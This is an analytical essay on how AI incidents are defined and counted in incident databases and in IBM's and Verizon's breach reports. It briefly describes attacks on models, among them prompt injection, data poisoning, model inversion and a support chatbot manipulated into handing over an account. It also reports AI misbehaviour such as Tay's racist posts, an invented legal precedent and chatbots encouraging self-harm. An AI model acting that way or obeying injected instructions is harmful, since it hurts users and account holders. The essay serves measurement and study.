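# What should count as an AI incident in breach statistics and incident databases

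## What an AI incident count measures

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system is involved in harm. International bodies, volunteer groups, security companies and legislatures have begun to count such events through public databases, breach surveys and mandatory reports. Each scheme has its own tests for "involved" and "harm", so the same event can be included in one count but not another.

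A leak of job applications in 2025 is an example. Many McDonald's franchisees screen applicants through a website called McHire, where Olivia, a chatbot built by Paradox.ai, collects their details. Two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, found that they could get into the site's back end, which gave access to the personal data of some 64 million applicants. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that they got in through a weak password. Nothing Olivia wrote or decided contributed to the leak.

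The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents and hazards from the news. The monitor includes the McDonald's leak, under the title *McDonald's AI Hiring Bot Exposes Millions of Applicants' Data* (OECD, 2025), because an AI chatbot was used for hiring and collected the data. The same leak appears to fall outside the current rules of the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) excludes a very similar case, in which a company's AI programme exposes employee data through conventional access controls and no AI component causes the exposure. Yet the AIID lists the McDonald's leak as *Incident 1179*, in an entry that predates the current guide, so whether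 a leak counts can depend on the year as well as the database.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Nearly every definition starts from harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's scheme, in which an event is an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and a hazard if it could plausibly do so. "Use" includes deliberate misuse.

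The schemes differ on near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD's experts first placed them in a separate tier between hazards and incidents. *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (Perset, Aranda et al., 2023) reports that the experts dropped this tier because they saw no objective way to tell when a hazard had come close enough to count. The OECD therefore treats near misses as hazards. AIID treats them as incidents if something outside the system prevented the harm. It would count a case in which a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice, but usually not one in which a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. A draft international standard, which Garris presented at a May 2026 workshop in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, is broader still and defines an incident as any event that "results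 or can result in harm".

An incident count can reasonably include near misses or leave them out. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points to aviation, where international rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, and to banking, where the Basel II rules treat them as input to risk management. Both fields study near misses to learn before somebody gets hurt. A scheme meant to hold companies responsible has less use for them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, since the prospect of a fine discourages people from volunteering information. But readers cannot compare a total that includes near misses with one that leaves them out.

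In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) distinguishes vulnerability repositories, which describe potential weaknesses, from incident databases, which record what happened, to whom and with what consequences. A breach is a security event in which data reach someone with no authority to have them, though IBM's annual survey of breach costs uses a wider definition that includes data potentially put at risk. The McHire password was a vulnerability for as long as it remained in place, and on most readings a breach occurred once two outsiders had logged in.

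### Four kinds of event

Under the heading of "AI incident" sit events with quite different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the next.

A model failure is harm that comes from what a model outputs or does while nobody is attacking or abusing it, as when a legal drafting tool invents a precedent and a lawyer files it in court. Misuse is harm that a person uses an AI system to cause, as when fraudsters use a deepfake of an executive to trick a company into making a payment. A conventional cyberattack uses ordinary means, even if the victim is an AI company. An example is the theft of a chatbot maker's customer records with a stolen password. A product defect is a fault in design, manufacture or warnings that existing safety rules would cover whether or not the product contained AI, such as a household robot battery that overheats and starts a fire.

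These kinds overlap, and the most common overlap is between misuse and failure. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with malicious code and gets it. If anyone can download the model and run it without safeguards, the case is only misuse. If the developer hosts the model and has trained it to refuse such requests, the safeguards have also failed. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, also calls the second case a security incident, because the system did something for an outsider that it was not supposed to do. As developers add safeguards, more of the same misuse therefore also counts as a failure or a security incident, even if criminals do nothing different.

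Older cases are also hard to classify. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist and antisemitic messages on Twitter after users goaded it. McGregor uses Tay to illustrate security incidents, but it could equally count as a model failure, since Tay was not fit for release if users could get it to post racist messages within a day.

Product defects overlap with model failures because product law keeps widening. Perset and colleagues note that the European Union's General Product Safety Regulation of 2023 covers risks to mental health from digitally connected products, especially for children. If a chatbot's text harms a child, the incident could then be both a model failure and a product defect. McGregor adds that product liability makes accidents and malfunctions the politically difficult category to collect, presumably because plaintiffs can sue using the same records that engineers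 use to fix products. If so, counts of failures will understate how often models fail.

Researchers don't agree even on how many categories of AI incident to use. Raunak and Cihon (2026), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), propose two in *AI Incident Management*: attacks on AI systems, and harm through AI systems. Their second category includes both a criminal who gets a model's help with a bioweapon and a model that encourages a user's delusions. McGregor classifies the first as misuse and the second as an accident. Atherton and McGregor treat misuse, failure and security as overlapping lenses, so a single record can fall under several. These choices affect what a pie chart of incidents shows. If each event gets only one label, the size of each slice depends on a rule about which label takes precedence, and readers may never see that rule. The slices add up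 to more than 100% when events get several labels.

### Where the AI system stood

It helps to separate the kind of event from AI's role in it. An AI system can be the attacker's tool or target, the source of the harm, or merely present.

AI is the tool in misuse and the source of harm in model failure. The other two kinds of incident are harder to match to a single role. A conventional attack may target an AI system, as when a thief steals a model, or it may target an AI company's payroll server, in which case AI is only present. One system can also have two roles, as when an attacker manipulates a support chatbot into handing over a customer's account. The chatbot is the target, but its own action also does the damage.

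Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, divides AI's roles from the point of view of the people who respond to attacks. AI may be the victim; it may be a deceiver, writing better phishing messages for an attacker or posing as a decoy for a defender; or it may multiply the force of either side. Nelson also points out that in some incidents only the attacker uses AI, so the victim may own no AI system. A survey about attacks on companies' AI will miss these incidents, and a survey about attackers' methods will count them only if the victims learn what the methods were.

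Incidents in which AI's role is "merely present" inflate counts most easily. Atherton and McGregor warn editors about three kinds: those that involve data collected for AI training, a programme that an organisation calls "AI", or an AI company.

### The substitution test

We can distinguish an AI system's involvement in an event from its mere presence by asking whether the event would have happened in the same way if ordinary software or a person had been doing the same job. McHire would have leaked the same records through the same password if it had used a plain web form instead of Olivia, so AI was merely present. AI was involved in the case of the invented precedent, because a case-law search engine used in place of the drafting tool would not have made one up.

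AIID editors apply nearly the same test, which lawyers call a "but-for" test. They ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the AI system. Removing a system is different from replacing it. If McHire's chatbot were removed and not replaced, there might be no applications to leak, and by that reasoning almost any system would be a cause of almost anything that happens to its data. Atherton and McGregor avoid this problem because their fuller version of the test concerns the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority rather than its existence.

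The test's two comparisons, with ordinary software and with a person, can disagree. Ordinary software cannot imitate a particular person's voice on demand, but a gifted mimic can. Speed and scale are a bigger problem. A person could write any single message in a phishing campaign, but no person could write a million overnight, each tailored to its reader. Whether the event would have happened "in the same way" without AI therefore depends on whether the event is one message or the whole campaign, and the test has no threshold for how large a difference in speed counts.

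Some events have several causes. The support chatbot gave away the account because an attacker manipulated it, the company had given it authority over accounts, and no employee checked. The customer would have kept the account if any one of these causes had been absent. Atherton and McGregor require only that the system had an important role, not that it was the sole or dominant cause. That seems the sensible rule for a database, but it means that a count of AI incidents is not a count of harms that better AI would have prevented.

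### Why a count is not a rate

A scheme with perfectly clear definitions would still publish a number that measures several things at once. The number it records is a product:

*recorded incidents = events × share detected × share reported × share admitted*

Each share applies to whatever the one before it let through. "Events" here means the widest set that anybody might call AI incidents, the McHire leak included, and the last share is the work of the inclusion rule, the scheme's test for what counts. An invented example shows how far the total can drift from the danger:

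- Year 1: 1,000 events × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 100 recorded
- Year 2: 1,000 events × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 200 recorded
- True rate in both years: 1,000 events in 10 million uses, or 1 in 10,000

Only the share of events reported has changed, as it might after a new law or a burst of press interest. Growth in use would have the same effect. If there were 20 million uses and 2,000 events, and the shares were the same as in the first year, the scheme would again record 200, while the rate would still be one event per 10,000 uses.

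Few hard figures exist for the share of AI incidents that are detected or reported. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The study cannot cover incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. A slide at the NIST workshop in May 2026 showed AIID's incidents growing rapidly, with a note that most incidents of harm from AI go unreported.

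The total also depends on the unit counted. By March 2026 AIID held 5,499 reports about 1,366 distinct incidents, so counting reports gives a total four times as large. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people. EU rules for financial firms offer a partial answer by grouping related incidents that share a root cause.

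Turning a count into a rate requires a denominator, the population or amount of use to divide by. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which the denominator changes the conclusion. They examined how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations where US users sought support about it. A search of AIID found two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The OECD's monitor returned eight for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only one and three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

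They then estimated the real totals from OpenAI's published figures on how many users show signs of suicidal planning and how often its models respond badly, and scaled these up to all chatbots. By this estimate, harmful conversations rose 1.7-fold, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while one database's incident count rose sixfold. Conversations in which such harm could happen rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that were harmful fell from about 60% to 33%.

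The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's, whose share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the period. Mengesha and colleagues' simulation, which accounted for their uncertainties, gave a 59% chance that use was growing while harm per conversation fell, and about a 10% chance that both were getting worse, with the rest undecided. The improvement is therefore only more likely than not. Anyone planning crisis services would still want the absolute figure, which went up.

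This kind of denominator is easiest to find for model failures, because companies know roughly how many people use their products. It mostly doesn't exist for misuse and cyberattacks, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams with their method, and they could classify voice-clone fraud only by using a broad population as the denominator instead of the people fraudsters had targeted.

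## IBM's breach survey and its three AI percentages

A survey has an advantage over an incident database because it has a denominator, the number of organisations that answered. IBM publishes a survey every summer on what data breaches cost, and since 2025 it has included questions about AI. Trade magazines, law firms and security vendors widely quote the resulting percentages, but the percentages are shares of an unusual group of organisations and measure three different things.

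### How the survey works

The Ponemon Institute, which researches privacy and information security, does the fieldwork for IBM's breach survey. IBM sponsors the survey, analyses the answers and publishes the results. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), Ponemon recruited 600 organisations across 17 industries that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. It held 3,470 interviews with people who knew about the breaches, from chief executives to IT staff. The 2026 edition has nearly the same design. It covers 602 organisations, and the magazine *CFO* (2026) reported that it drew on 3,558 interviews.

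Every organisation in the sample had a breach, so the survey can't show how likely a breach is. If one company in ten has a breach in a given year, and 13% of those breaches involve an attack on the company's AI, then 1.3% of all companies have such a breach that year, not 13%.

IBM counts as a breach any event in which records with personal, financial, medical or other confidential data "are potentially put at risk", even if nobody took or looked at the data. But Ponemon leaves out very small and very large breaches. Those in the 2025 report ranged from 2,960 to 113,620 records, and the McHire leak would have been excluded because it was hundreds of times larger than the upper figure.

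IBM warns that "margins of error and confidence intervals can't be applied to this data", because Ponemon did not choose the organisations at random. IBM believes that the sample leans toward organisations with more mature privacy or security programmes, and nobody tested whether those that declined to take part were different. Ponemon also recruits a new sample each year, matched to the last on features such as industry and headcount, so the figures can change between editions even if no organisation has changed. *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the 2026 edition by the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, lists much the same limits.

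Even a random sample of 600 would leave a margin of error of almost three percentage points either way on a figure of 13%. The real error could be larger, and nobody can calculate it. National and regional figures are even less reliable. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach in the Benelux Rises* (2026) reports that AI enabled 26% of malicious breaches in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, from a sample of 34 organisations. If a little over half of those had a malicious breach, as in the global sample, the 26% represents about five organisations.

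### Three different measures

| What IBM measures | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on an organisation's AI models or applications | 13% | 21% |
| Attackers' use of AI | 16% of breaches | 25% of malicious breaches |
| Security incidents involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |

AI is the target when someone attacks a model or application, and the tool when an attacker uses it to write a phishing email or imitate an executive's voice. Shadow AI is employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not approved. A shadow AI incident may involve no attacker, as when a clerk pastes customer records into a personal chatbot account.

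These percentages shouldn't be added together, because one breach can belong to all three categories. For example, a criminal could use AI to write a phishing email, and use that email to steal an employee's password to an unapproved AI application that holds customer data. IBM does not publish how often the categories overlap. In 2025 the share of organisations in at least one category could have been anywhere from 20%, if every organisation in the two smaller groups was also in the shadow AI group, to 49%, if no organisation was in more than one group. That year, 8% of respondents were also unsure whether their breach involved an attack on their AI, and 11% were unsure whether they had had a shadow AI incident.

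A journalist could take three accurate headlines from the 2026 edition. One in five breached organisations had an attack on their AI systems, attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches, and more than four in ten breached organisations had a shadow AI incident. A fourth headline could come from a separate survey, in which two-thirds of executives told IBM that an AI-enabled attack had targeted their organisation in the past year, though being targeted is a much lower threshold than being breached.

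IBM changed the measure in its press release headline between 2025 and 2026. IBM's *13% of organizations reported breaches of AI models or applications* (2025) is about attacks on AI, while its *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) is about attacks that use AI. Someone who read only the headlines would think that one number had nearly doubled, from 13% to 25%.

### The base of the one-in-four figure

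The 2026 release describes the one-in-four result as a 56% increase over the previous year. IBM evidently compared the new 25% with the 16% in its 2025 report, since 25 divided by 16 is 1.56.

However, the two percentages as printed have different bases. The 2025 report gives 16% as the share of all data breaches in which attackers used AI. The 25% in the 2026 edition is a share of the organisations that experienced a malicious attack, which excludes breaches that began with human error or an IT failure. ComplexDiscovery, CFO and Underhill's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) all give this base.

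Malicious attacks caused 51% of the breaches in the 2025 sample. If we borrow that share for 2026, a quarter of malicious breaches is about 13% of all breaches. The actual share for 2026 was 55%, according to FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026), which moves the answer only slightly:

- With the 2025 malicious share: 0.25 × 0.51 = 0.13
- With the 2026 malicious share: 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.14

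Using the denominators IBM printed, attackers used AI in 16% of all breaches in the 2025 edition and 14% in the 2026 edition. The share also falls when measured against malicious breaches alone, because 16% of all breaches in 2025 would be 31% of malicious ones, so neither comparison shows the 56% rise. Both conversions assume that attackers used AI only in breaches that IBM classes as malicious. If IBM counts some victims of AI-written phishing under human error, the true share for 2026 would be a little higher than 14%.

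Ponemon may instead have put the 2025 question only to organisations with a malicious breach. In that case, the 16% was a share of malicious breaches and the 2025 report labelled it wrongly. IBM's 56% figure would then compare shares of the same kind of breach.

| Reading of the 2025 figure | Share of all breaches, 2025 | Share of all breaches, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% of all breaches, as printed | 16% (96 organisations) | 14% (83 organisations) |
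| 16% of malicious breaches only | 8% (49 organisations) | 14% (83 organisations) |

The 2025 report doesn't print the question behind its 16%, so its text doesn't show which reading is correct. The charitable reading is plausible because a company that repeats a survey normally compares each question with itself, but the 2025 report uses the all-breaches wording every time it gives the figure. The estimate for 2026 is about 14% on both readings, but the trend could be a small fall or a large rise. Until IBM publishes the question, anyone quoting the 56% should mention that the direction of the trend is uncertain.

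IBM's own publicity adds to the confusion. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) refers to malicious breaches in its headline, but its text states that more than one in four organisations globally experienced AI-generated attacks. Coverage elsewhere tends to omit the word "malicious". Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reported that attackers used AI in one in four data breaches, nearly double the 14%. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), by the law firm Baker Donelson, gives the figure as more than one in four organisations.

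The web page for IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) advertises a "56% increase in AI-driven attacks". The survey cannot show whether the number of attacks rose, because Ponemon recruits about 600 organisations each year regardless of how many breaches occur worldwide. It can only detect a change in the mix of breaches.

### Who decides that an attacker used AI

The people Ponemon interviews judge for themselves whether the attack on them involved AI. A cloned voice on a recorded call may be detectable, but a well-written phishing email looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. In the 2026 edition, 11% of organisations with a malicious attack could not tell whether the attacker had used AI. If AI was involved in all of those cases, the 25% would become 36%.

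The security company Sophos investigates intrusions directly and still finds it hard to tell whether attackers used AI. Its *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes AI assistance as invisible in the technical records of many incidents, and concludes that the true prevalence is probably higher than any vendor can prove. One of the company's clearer cases was unusual because the attackers had left their development framework on a device that Sophos could examine.

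That suggests an undercount, but respondents can also overcount. Some may assume that AI wrote any polished email, and it is less embarrassing to be breached by a sophisticated new attack than by an old trick.

The mix of reported techniques gives some reason to suspect that the survey partly measures what victims notice. In 2025, AI-written phishing and similar messages made up 37% of the AI-driven attacks and deepfakes 35%. ComplexDiscovery reports that in 2026 deepfakes and impersonation made up 45%, AI-enabled malware 19% and phishing 17%. Attackers may have changed their habits, or they may have written as many emails with AI as before while fewer victims recognized them as AI-written.

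The cost figures raise a similar doubt. In the 2026 edition, malicious attacks with AI cost an average of $6.04 million, compared with $5.03 million for those without it. AI may well make attacks more damaging, but organisations probably also investigate expensive breaches more thoroughly, and so are more likely to find signs of AI.

### What went wrong in the attacks on AI

An "attack on an AI model or application" sounds like an attack that exploits something peculiar to AI. Many of those in the survey were more ordinary. IBM asked the affected organisations in 2025 what kind of incident they had, and allowed more than one answer. Since 13% of 600 is 78, the percentages stand for small numbers:

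| Type of incident, 2025 | Share of the 78 | Organisations, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised apps, APIs or plug-ins | 30% | 23 |
| Model inversion | 24% | 19 |
| Model evasion | 21% | 16 |
| Prompt injection | 17% | 13 |
| Data poisoning | 15% | 12 |

An API lets one program send requests to another, and a thief with a stolen API key can misuse it whether or not a model handles the requests. The other four types target the model. Model inversion reconstructs confidential training data from a model's answers, and model evasion manipulates an input so that the model misjudges it. Prompt injection inserts instructions into text that the model reads, and data poisoning corrupts the data it learns from.

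Compromised apps, APIs and plug-ins were the most common single type, which IBM emphasised in 2025, but the four model-level types together drew about 60 mentions against 23. The 2025 data therefore do not support the idea that attacks on AI are mostly ordinary attacks on the systems around it. They do not refute it either, because some of these attacks are hard to recognise. Model inversion, for example, only requires sending queries to the model, so it is unclear how 19 organisations knew it had happened to them. Prompt injection affected about 2% of the whole sample.

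The 2026 figures fit the ordinary explanation better. Compromised apps, APIs and plug-ins accounted for 27% of the incidents. Cloud misconfigurations affecting AI workloads, a category absent from the 2025 chart, accounted for another 27%. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a later version of the ComplexDiscovery article, confirms that these were the two most reported types.

Many of these cases would fail the substitution test, because a cloud server that anyone can open leaks its contents whether they belong to a chatbot or a payroll program. About 126 organisations make up the 21% in 2026, and each of the two leading types covers about 34 of them. Removing both groups would cut the 21% to about 10% if no organisation named both types or also reported an attack on the model itself. Any overlap would leave a higher figure. Some of the removed cases would still belong in the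 count, such as one in which an attacker took over a plug-in and used it to make an AI agent act on false instructions.

Breaches involving compromised apps, APIs and plug-ins cost an average of $4.37 million in 2026, less than the $4.99 million average for all breaches. Model inversion averaged $6.07 million and prompt injection $5.89 million. A security chief who ranks threats by frequency will therefore start with API keys and cloud settings, while one who ranks them by cost per breach will start with the model. If the 2026 counts for the costly types were as small as those of 2025, a few very expensive breaches could have produced these higher averages.

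### Testing the access-control finding

In 2026, 92% of these victims lacked proper access controls on their AI, compared with 97% in 2025. These controls include multifactor authentication and role-based permissions. The 92% figure proves little on its own, because the share could be just as high among all organisations.

IBM does supply a comparison. Only 40% of all the organisations in the 2026 study used access controls on their AI models and data, so about 60% did not report any. The victims were therefore worse protected than the sample as a whole, though by much less than "92%" suggests to a reader who assumes that most organisations have such controls. If both questions measured the same thing, the rest follows by arithmetic:

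- With access controls: 241 organisations, of which 10 had an attack on their AI (4%)
- Without access controls: 361 organisations, of which 116 had one (32%)

The eightfold difference is large enough that access controls probably have some effect, but several things could distort it. "Proper" controls may be a stricter standard than any controls, and an organisation whose AI has just been breached is likely to decide that its controls were not proper, which would exaggerate the difference. Organisations that use no AI would shrink it, because they have no AI controls and no AI to attack. Everyone in the sample had some kind of breach, so organisations whose controls kept attackers out altogether are missing. The 4% and 32% therefore measure how often a breach came through AI, not how likely an organisation was to have a breach.

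IBM also has a commercial interest in this finding. ComplexDiscovery notes that IBM sells the identity, encryption and security automation products that the results favour, but that this doesn't make the data wrong. The commercial interest is still a reason to print the 40% baseline next to the 92%.

### Shadow AI as a breach category

Shadow AI had the highest percentage of the three and the largest rise, from 20% to 43%. It is also the loosest category. In 2025 Ponemon asked: "Has your organization experienced a security incident involving shadow AI?" A yes does not show whether that incident was the breach under study, or whether any data got out. IBM's report nonetheless describes the 20% as organisations that suffered a breach due to shadow AI. Cybersecurity Dive then reported that one in five had experienced "a cyberattack" because of it, although an employee carelessly pasting data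 into an AI tool is not an attack.

In IBM's 2025 survey, 44% of the organisations with a shadow AI incident reported that it compromised data. In 2026, 49% reported data loss or compromise. Multiplying these by the headline figures gives about 9% of the sample in 2025 and 21% in 2026. The share still more than doubles, but it is less than half the headline figure in each year. The other incidents might also count as breaches under IBM's wide definition.

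What counts as shadow AI also depends on the employer. Pasting records into an unapproved chatbot counts, but it stops counting once the company approves the chatbot. Only 32% of the organisations in the 2026 study had a finished AI policy, and it is unclear how the others decided which tools were unapproved. Better detection does not seem to explain the rise, since the share of organisations that regularly audited for unapproved AI fell from 34% to 29%. Wider use of AI at work probably explains some of it, but the survey has no figure for how much employees used these tools, so it can't show whether each use became riskier.

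Breaches that involved shadow AI cost about $200,000 more than the average breach in 2025. The better-known figure of $670,000 is the difference in breach costs between organisations with high levels of shadow AI and those with little or none. Organisations that use unapproved tools heavily may also have weak security in other ways, so the $670,000 isn't the cost of a shadow AI incident.

### The case for a wide category

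IBM has a reasonable argument for counting an exposed API as an AI breach. In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), Limor Kessem, who leads the company's cyber crisis management work, argues that many of these breaches stem from weaknesses in the organisation's wider systems rather than flaws in a particular model. She infers from the similar incident rates for open-source models and vendors' products that how an organisation secures its AI matters more than where it gets it. The organisation therefore has to protect everything connected to the model. A narrow count would leave out the most common ways attackers get in, and might lead companies to buy prompt-injection filters but leave their API keys exposed.

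This is right for somebody who has to secure a company's AI. Many of the connections between a chatbot and a customer database exist only because the company installed the chatbot, so the risk arrived with the AI even if the weakness is an old one. Somebody who wants to know whether AI has created a new kind of danger could draw a different conclusion from the same evidence. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes the leading causes as the identity, API and cloud problems that organisations have struggled with for years, now affecting a valuable new asset.

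The label matters because, as SecureWorld observes, security teams use the report to justify next year's budget. A 21% rate of "AI breaches" could support a request for specialised AI defences, even though a better-configured cloud server would have helped many of the victims more. IBM could keep its wide category and avoid most of this problem by also publishing how many organisations reported only an ordinary weakness, only an attack on the model, or both.

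## Verizon's breach report and the headline about AI

IBM asks breached organisations whether their attackers used AI, but the much larger annual study of breaches by Verizon, a US telecoms company, gives no figure for this. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with a software vulnerability, whether or not AI was involved. In May 2026 several outlets, citing Verizon, misreported this as the share of breaches in which AI had helped attackers.

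### How Verizon counts

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 31,000 incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Almost a hundred organisations contributed records, among them forensics firms, law enforcement agencies and insurers. Verizon added its own investigations and publicly disclosed cases.

Verizon defines an incident as a security event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset, and a breach as an incident in which data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party, "not just potential exposure". IBM's definition of a breach is much wider and includes data potentially put at risk. Verizon recorded 525 incidents involving lost or stolen devices but counted only 88 of them (17%) as breaches, compared with 82% a year earlier. One possible reason it gives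 is that the owners couldn't tell whether anyone had looked at the data.

Verizon's sample is not random either. The published margin of error for breaches, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points, covers only chance variation. Verizon acknowledges that very common types of breach, such as ransomware, might be overrepresented because so many samples of them are available.

Verizon combines records from many sources by converting them into a common scheme called VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing), which describes each event by its actor, action, asset and attribute. If a criminal gang exploits a flaw in a web server and copies customer records, the gang is the actor, the exploit is the action, the server is the asset, and the affected attribute is confidentiality. The actions fall into seven categories: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental.

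None of the action fields is specifically for AI. VERIS's *Threat Actions*, the documentation for this part of the scheme, lists fields such as the variety of action, its vector, free-text notes and, for some actions, extras such as the vulnerability that an attacker exploited. Verizon keeps the permitted answers in a separate file that it can update more often than the scheme itself, so it could add an AI option there. If it already has one, its chapter on AI doesn't use it. An investigator could mention AI in the notes, but Verizon couldn't calculate a reliable percentage from notes that only some investigators write.

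VERIS also has a section called the value chain, for what attackers do before an attack. It includes the software an attacker has to develop, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which maps VERIS to another catalogue of attack methods. An investigator could record an AI-written exploit there, but the entry would presumably look the same if a person had written the exploit.

Attacks on AI systems are also hard to find in the data. VERIS reserves the social category for attacks that deceive people, and Verizon's definition of a "person" asset jokingly excludes chatbots. If an attacker talked a support chatbot into handing over an account, the investigator would probably have to code it as hacking a server, alongside thousands of ordinary break-ins. Verizon discusses the 2025 theft of access tokens from Salesloft Drift, a chat tool with AI features, only as a third-party breach.

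### From 31% to a headline about AI

The 31% describes the first step of a breach, which Verizon calls the initial access vector. It rose from 20% in the previous edition. Its base leaves out breaches that came from employees' errors or misuse of their access, since nobody had to break in. That leaves 20,023 breaches out of 22,624:

- Breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability: 0.31 × 20,023 = about 6,200
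- Share of all breaches: 6,200 ÷ 22,624 = about 27%

In the previous edition, credential abuse, which includes the use of stolen passwords, was the most common first step in a breach, at 22%. It has since fallen to 13%, partly because Verizon began to track pretexting, in which an attacker uses an invented story to manipulate somebody in a live exchange, as a separate first step. Without that change, credential abuse would have been 16%. It remains the most common method, at 39%, if we count every stage of a breach. The data therefore support the claim that more breaches now begin with vulnerabilities than with stolen credentials, but not the broader claim that stolen credentials now matter less than vulnerabilities.

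The connection to AI first appeared in Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which describes the 31% as the share of "all breaches" that start with "vulnerability exploitation in an AI world". The last four words may mean only that these breaches happened when AI was widespread, which was equally true of every other breach that year, but a reader could easily take them to mean that AI exploited the vulnerabilities.

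The release also states that attackers are using AI to cut the time they need to exploit known vulnerabilities "from months to mere hours". The report's chapters on vulnerabilities and AI contain no measurement of that time, though they do report how long defenders take to fix vulnerabilities.

Reuters covered the release the same day in David Shepardson's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*, which began by reporting that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had surpassed stolen credentials. Verizon's release also uses that phrase, but to refer to a topic that happened to be in the news at the same time. Reuters combined the two halves of Verizon's sentence into one finding. Even that finding would not justify the headline, because attackers do not necessarily use AI to exploit a vulnerability that AI detected. The Malaysian newspaper *The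 Star* ran the story under that headline.

Other outlets made the claim more specific. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* claimed in its headline that AI helped hackers exploit vulnerabilities in 31% of recent breaches. Three days after the report's release, Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, published a notice with nearly the same wording, *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). A security manager in Bangkok could reasonably have taken the notice as an official finding. The mistake was avoidable, since Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* covered the same material without mentioning AI in its headline.

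The Hackread and ThaiCERT headlines are right only if AI helped in every breach that began with an exploited vulnerability. If it helped in a tenth of them, the figure would be about 3% of all breaches. Verizon's data doesn't show how many of them involved AI. The share of all breaches involving AI could also be higher than 31%, because attackers could have used AI in the 16% that began with phishing, or at a later stage of any breach.

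### Why exploitation rose

AI could still explain some of the rise from 20% to 31%, but Verizon's figures suggest several other causes. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. One reason is that the median organisation had 16 of these vulnerabilities to fix, up from 11.

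Many of the vulnerabilities were also old. Verizon found that, of the listed vulnerabilities with detectable activity, attackers were exploiting nearly half almost every day. Only 20% of that group had entered the public register in 2024 or 2025. Nobody needed AI to discover the other 80%, though an attacker could have used it to write code to exploit them.

Changes in data collection may also have contributed. For this edition, Verizon gathered more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. When a gang uses one flaw against hundreds of companies, each victim can count as a separate breach, so a few big campaigns can raise the share even if most attackers work as they did before. Verizon does not separate these causes, so nobody can say how much of the rise AI might explain.

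### The evidence in the AI chapter

Verizon's evidence about attackers' use of AI comes from a different group than the people behind its 22,000 breaches. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supplied data on 793 malicious users whose accounts it had banned. Only AI users could be in this group, so it doesn't show what share of the people behind the breaches used AI. The data also don't show which of the 793 breached anyone, and they leave out attackers who used other companies' models or whom Anthropic didn't catch.

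Exploiting vulnerabilities accounted for 32% of the ways of getting into a system that these users sought AI help with. That figure is a share of 837 observations of techniques on one AI platform, and its similarity to the 31% of breaches is a coincidence.

Verizon concludes that AI's main effect so far is "operational", meaning that it helps attackers automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect. To test this, its researchers looked up each technique in a public catalogue of attack methods and counted the known hacking tools that used it. The median was 55 tools, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known tool.

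This is good evidence that the banned users mostly wanted help with familiar tasks, but weaker evidence that they did nothing new, because Anthropic sorted their activity into the catalogue's existing categories. Verizon points out that "rare" in this analysis means uncommon within the catalogue, not novel. An unusual combination of ordinary techniques would also look ordinary if each step were counted separately.

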